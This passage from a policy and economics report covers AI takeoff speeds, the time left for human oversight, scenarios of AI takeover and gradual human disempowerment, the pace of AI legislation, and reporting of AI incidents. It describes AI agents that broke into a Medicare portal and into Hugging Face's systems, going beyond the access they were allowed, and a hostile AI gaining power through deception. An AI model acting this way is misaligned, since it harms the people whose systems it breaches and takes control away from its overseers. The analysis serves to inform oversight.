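Christiano expects such complementarity and the time it takes to build computers and other capital to slow the takeoff. But growth in AI output could speed up if most AI systems worked on improving AI. He first gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance and later raised this to 40–50%, mostly for cases near the boundary. The label matters little in those cases, because a rise of 95% over four years would feel almost the same as a rise of 105%.

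### A transition between two thresholds

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, measure the transition by how much AI must improve rather than in years. Their model divides workers into three groups: those AI can replace, such as translators and routine coders; those who build AI but also work in other industries, such as engineers and researchers; and those who neither build AI nor lose their work to it, such as doctors and teachers.

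Firms begin to use AI when its productivity reaches a lower threshold. At an upper threshold, AI does all the replaceable work outside the AI industry, and the people who used to do that work help to build AI. From the formulas for the two thresholds,

upper / lower = ((1 + c × S/C) / r)^c

Here r is the replaceable workers' share of the work of building AI, and c = 1 − r is the engineers' share. S and C are the weights of replaceable work and engineers' work in the rest of the economy. The table sets S = C and converts the ratio into years at two rates of improvement.

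| Replaceable workers' share in building AI | How much AI's productivity must rise | Years if it doubles yearly | Years if it grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7-fold | 0.8 | 6 |
| 10% | 14-fold | 4 | 28 |
| 1% | 189-fold | 8 | 55 |
| 0% | Without limit | Never complete | Never complete |

The transition lasts longer if displaced workers can contribute little to building AI, because they stay in their old occupations and accept lower pay. It also lasts longer if the rest of the economy depends heavily on replaceable work. A monopoly slows the transition by charging more for AI. Retraining some replaceable workers as engineers brings both thresholds forward in the same proportion, so the ratio between them does not change.

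If displaced workers had no role in building AI, people would always do some of the replaceable work, so the transition would never be complete. But their share of that work would fall to a tenth once AI was 19 times as productive as at the lower threshold, which would take just over four years if its productivity doubled every year. As with farming and foraging, the date when coexistence ends depends on how small a remaining share still counts as substantial.

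The model takes AI's progress as given and leaves out chips, power stations and robots. It also assumes that people always build AI. If AI did most of that work, the share done by displaced workers would no longer determine how long the transition lasted.

### How much labour the AI supply chain still needs

Economists could measure how close AI is to building itself by adding up the human work in its whole supply chain, including power generation, chip factories, data centres and software. An AI company's payroll understates this work because it omits suppliers' labour. Suppose the company spends $100 to provide a service, with $10 going to its staff and $90 to suppliers. If half of the suppliers' revenue eventually goes to wages, labour accounts for $55 of the $100.

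The trend in labour per unit of output matters more than its current level. Suppose the chain employs one million people and doubles its output every year. If each unit always takes the same amount of labour, the chain will need 128 million workers after seven years, and a shortage of people will stop its growth. If the labour per unit halves every year, one million workers will always be enough.

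Such a measurement would test for a change like the one Bouscasse and colleagues inferred from British land rents, when production came to depend less on land. For AI, the sign would be output growing rapidly while hours worked along the chain grew little. Measuring pay alone could mislead, because a few indispensable engineers might earn enough to keep labour's share high.

Stanford's Transformation Tracker follows capital's share along the electronics supply chain, and its reading in mid-2026 was neutral. Even if that chain used almost no labour, it would not transform the economy until the AI sector grew to produce most of total output.

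### Which past causes of delay apply to AI

A developer can copy a trained AI model in minutes, whereas farming spread only as fast as births and migration allowed, and factories had to build each tractor. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) therefore treats AI as "artificial labour", which does tasks like a worker but which owners can accumulate like machines. Each running copy still needs chips and electricity, and manual work also needs a robot. Because computing capacity is growing much faster than robot production, office work could change much sooner than construction work.

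AI that can help improve itself would shorten the time needed to adapt the technology to different jobs. Power looms and tractors spread slowly in part because engineers needed decades to make them suitable for every job. AI could do some of that engineering on its own successors, though this would help least where progress depends on slow experiments or on data from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better technical design cannot overcome limits outside the AI system, such as regulation, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

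AI also reaches customers through the internet and devices they already own, so it avoids the long wait for railways or power lines. But, as with electric motors, most of the benefit may not come until firms rearrange the work. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts. AI that can do an entire job requires less rearrangement, but someone still has to decide who checks the work and who is liable for mistakes.

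Old equipment should delay the shift from human labour to AI less than it delayed the shifts away from horses and steam engines. Employers pay wages month by month, so they can replace workers without waiting for a machine to wear out, except where contracts or the law make dismissal expensive. Workers could try to keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, as handloom weavers did. But the cost of an AI answer of a given quality has been falling about 16-fold a year, and no worker could match that for long on a task that AI does equally well.

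New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, much as new factories did with electric motors. Suppose only new firms do so, and 8% of the old firms' capacity closes each year. If the industry grows 2% a year, the formula for replacing old factories gives 23 years for old firms' share of capacity to fall from 100% to 10%. If AI raises the industry's growth to 30% a year, the fall takes six years.

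## How much time an overlap would leave for oversight of AI

The oversight window is the time between the first usable evidence of an AI-driven transition and the point after which people can no longer correct its course. The length of the overlap does not determine the length of this window. Suppose people and AI share production for 25 years, usable evidence appears in the second year, and in the sixth year one group gains control of AI so powerful that nobody can challenge it. Governments would have only four of those years to act.

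The window for oversight can also outlast the overlap. If AI did nearly all the work but people still controlled the courts, the armed forces and the power supply, they could still change how AI was used. In either case, a law helps only if it takes effect before the window closes.

### Why faster growth could come too late as a warning

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the case for a short window in the 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Kokotajlo calls the end of the window the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks of AI. It is more likely to be a period in which people gradually lose influence, but it could be the day a company deploys a dangerous system or finishes training it.

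Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays. Kokotajlo expects the delay before faster growth to be longer in many cases. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, and AI has to cost less than the workers it replaces. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist.

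An AI system with harmful aims might succeed without force by supporting the people who were already assuring governments that its developer's safety methods worked. Kokotajlo also considers a cold war in which rival powers keep their best AI secret, so that it affects the balance of power before it affects economic output. AI might also speed up research so much that dangerous systems exist before companies have put the first useful ones to work.

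Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to follow its old trend. Christiano objected that growth had already accelerated. In the estimates Christiano used, Britain's population grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, while the world's growth rate doubled from 0.09% to 0.18%. Kokotajlo accepted that the example was weaker than it had seemed. It still gives the argument some support, because growth of 0.18% a year adds only 13% in 70 years, which nobody at the time could have recognised as a new trend.

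Kokotajlo would judge how much warning people are getting by other signs:

- whether smaller failures happen first, so that people can learn from them;
- how widely people understand the risks;
- whether many projects have highly capable AI, or only a few;
- whether the leading systems differ or are variants of a single model;
- how fast and how strangely the world is changing.

These are harder to measure than output, and Kokotajlo offers no precise thresholds for them. He thinks AI companies' share prices are a much better signal than world output, though still not a great one.

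### Whether wide use would come first

Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return. AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could profit from each system in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. By the time a system was able to seize power, many firms would already rely on weaker ones. Failures of those weaker systems would cost money and attract attention, and customers and governments would demand safeguards.

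This is a good reason to expect some warning, but the warning need not come from faster growth. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, profitable AI products and a series of smaller failures have alarmed everyone, yet the point of no return still comes before output accelerates. New technologies can also reduce measured output at first, as in the productivity J-curve. And people learn little from using AI products about the systems that developers use internally before selling them.

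The evidence from 2026 supports Kokotajlo's doubts about output as a signal, since governments were already passing AI laws and responding to incidents while US output grew at an ordinary rate. Their responses to incidents also give some support to the view that people learn caution by using AI. This evidence can't show whether those lessons will come soon enough.

### How a long overlap could weaken human influence

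More time does not always help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if AI improved gradually and no AI system tried to seize power.

In their account, people influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because economies and governments need their work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. If AI replaced most workers, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

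Governments would also need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI with states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, but a government could build automated forces that would not.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem could make another worse. State payments could replace lost wages, for example, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies that gained from AI could also spend some of their profits lobbying against restrictions.

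People might not notice their loss of influence while they could still reverse it. Output could grow rapidly, and households could become richer through shares or state payments. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that people were keeping their influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring that influence more directly, through AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision.

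British history is consistent with part of this argument. Working people gained votes and union rights during the long overlap between farming and industry, but employers, tax collectors and armies needed them throughout. An equally long overlap with AI might not bring similar gains if that need disappeared.

The history of British landowners gives more reason to hope that such a decline would be slow. Profits overtook land rents around 1780, yet landowners still dominated Parliament half a century later. A group can therefore keep political power for decades after losing its economic lead. But AI could also take over the work of government, whereas Britain's manufacturers had no machines that could replace members of Parliament or judges.

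*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people lose influence for assuming that technical progress would continue uninterrupted. That assumption is questionable, because a society with failing schools and courts might struggle to keep improving AI. The objection is weaker once AI can do most of the research and build its own equipment. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible way for people to lose influence, but they do not measure an actual loss or show how long one would take.

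### How long AI laws have taken

The length of the window is unknown, but the time legislators need is easier to measure. The table measures it from the first proposal where possible. For Illinois, it starts from the governor's signature, which leaves out the time the bill spent in the legislature.

| Law | Start of the count | Duties begin | Months | Doublings at one every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
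| EU AI Act, main high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 80 and 88 | 11.4 and 12.6 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 1.7 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 3.1 |
| Illinois SB 315, in general | July 2026 (signed) | January 2027 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Illinois SB 315, independent audits | July 2026 (signed) | 2028 | at least 18 | at least 2.6 |

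The last column uses Korinek and McKelvey's estimate that US computing capacity for AI doubled about every seven months in 2025. Capacity measures how much AI the country can run, not how able each system is. But the length of the software tasks AI can complete has also been doubling every several months, so ability has been changing on a similar timescale. At the 2025 rate, capacity would grow about threefold in the time California took to prepare its law, ninefold in the time New York took and more than 2,000-fold in the time the EU took.

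The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act entered into force in August 2024, and some parts already apply. But a later amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Despite its early start, the EU will have taken more than six years to put its main rules into effect.

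California was much faster, partly because it had tried before. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) reports that the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 mainly requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

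New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the legislature passed it that June and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. Legislators then replaced the main text with one closer to California's law, as the New York State Senate version shows. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

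New York also had to create an office to oversee developers. The office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, nine months after Governor Hochul signed the law (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened its registration portal for developers in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit the same month (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

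Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These laws have taken far less time than British factory legislation, which needed 49 years to get from the Lancashire doctors' report to paid inspectors. But the quickest American laws mostly require disclosure, which is easier to agree on than restrictions, and New York could also borrow much of its wording from California. A law restricting what developers can build would probably take longer.

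### How soon governments learn of incidents

AI incidents can alert governments before faster growth does, but only if someone detects and reports them. A 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows how time can be lost before that happens. OpenAI had asked an AI agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

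Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
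| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) dates it to June, as the documents do.

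California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after they discover it. New York will give them 72 hours after they determine that one has happened, or learn enough to reasonably believe so. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day rule would have required a report by 27 August, 14 days sooner than OpenAI made one, and a 72-hour rule by 15 August, 26 days sooner. Neither rule would have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI found the breach.

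The breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident anyway. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers stolen models and loss of control only if they cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's definition is similar. The Australian government said no personal information had been accessed, and the data later became public.

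Another case shows why reporting rules depend on monitoring. An OpenAI agent spent days breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Better monitoring, or a quick way for the victim to notify the developer, could have helped during those days, but a shorter reporting deadline would not have, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

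Governments also need to read the reports they receive. OpenAI's email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The Australian government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. A relatively harmless failure therefore led to action, which fits the view that using AI teaches caution, but the action began only after a three-month delay.

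### Measures that need little time

Legislators can save time by passing rules before anyone needs them. California's and New York's laws already apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they can cover a new model without another vote. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such thresholds can become outdated as algorithms improve. Korinek and McKelvey assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match a given model to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, which would be below the threshold. California therefore requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

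Governments could also tie stronger duties to economic or technical indicators, but it is hard to choose a trigger that rarely goes off by accident. Suppose a government watches 12 indicators, each with a 5% chance of giving a strong signal when nothing has changed. If the indicators are independent, at least one will give a false signal 46% of the time, but three or more will do so only 2% of the time. Real indicators often move together, so the second figure would be higher. Requiring three signals would also delay the response to a real change.

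Tests of what AI can do are probably better triggers than economic output for rules about dangerous systems. SB 53 already requires large developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe what they will do when a model reaches them. But developers choose those thresholds themselves, so a company can make its own rules easy to satisfy.

Regular reports can help governments track systems that developers have not released. California and New York require large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use of their systems, normally every three months. At its 2025 growth rate, computing capacity would increase by about a third between reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

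An agency that can already make rules can respond without waiting for a new law. New York's office can require more reports, including information after an incident. Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". These powers are useful only if the agency has enough technical staff to decide when to use them.

Some preparation has to begin years in advance. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 delayed mandatory audits until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the field. A government that waited for clear evidence before training auditors probably could not hire them when it needed them.

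### The case against acting on weak signals

Early signals of an AI boom can be wrong. Rising productivity in the United States might be the start of one, but firms cutting surplus workers could also have caused the rise. If a government restricted AI after every ambiguous signal, it could delay useful products and lose public support for later warnings.

A law can also address the wrong problem. Britain's 1802 factory act protected apprentices just before steam power led manufacturers to hire other children instead. Detailed AI rules could become obsolete even faster, and companies might keep paying to comply after the rules stopped reducing risk. Small companies would find this hardest to afford, which is one reason California placed most duties on large developers.

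Kulveit and colleagues favour limits on AI's influence but acknowledge that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Countries that accepted such limits could fall behind those that did not, so a limit that sacrifices a lot of value might need international agreement to work.

These arguments are strong against expensive restrictions but weaker against monitoring and reporting. Suppose a measure would prevent $20 billion of damage if the danger is real. If it costs $1 billion, it is worth taking when the probability of danger is above 5%, but if it costs $10 billion, the probability must be above 50%.

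Waiting for better evidence can be sensible when a decision is expensive and hard to reverse, but only if the evidence is likely to arrive while there is still time to act on it. Legislators can limit the harm from a mistake by giving early rules an expiry date, so that they lapse unless later evidence justifies renewing them.
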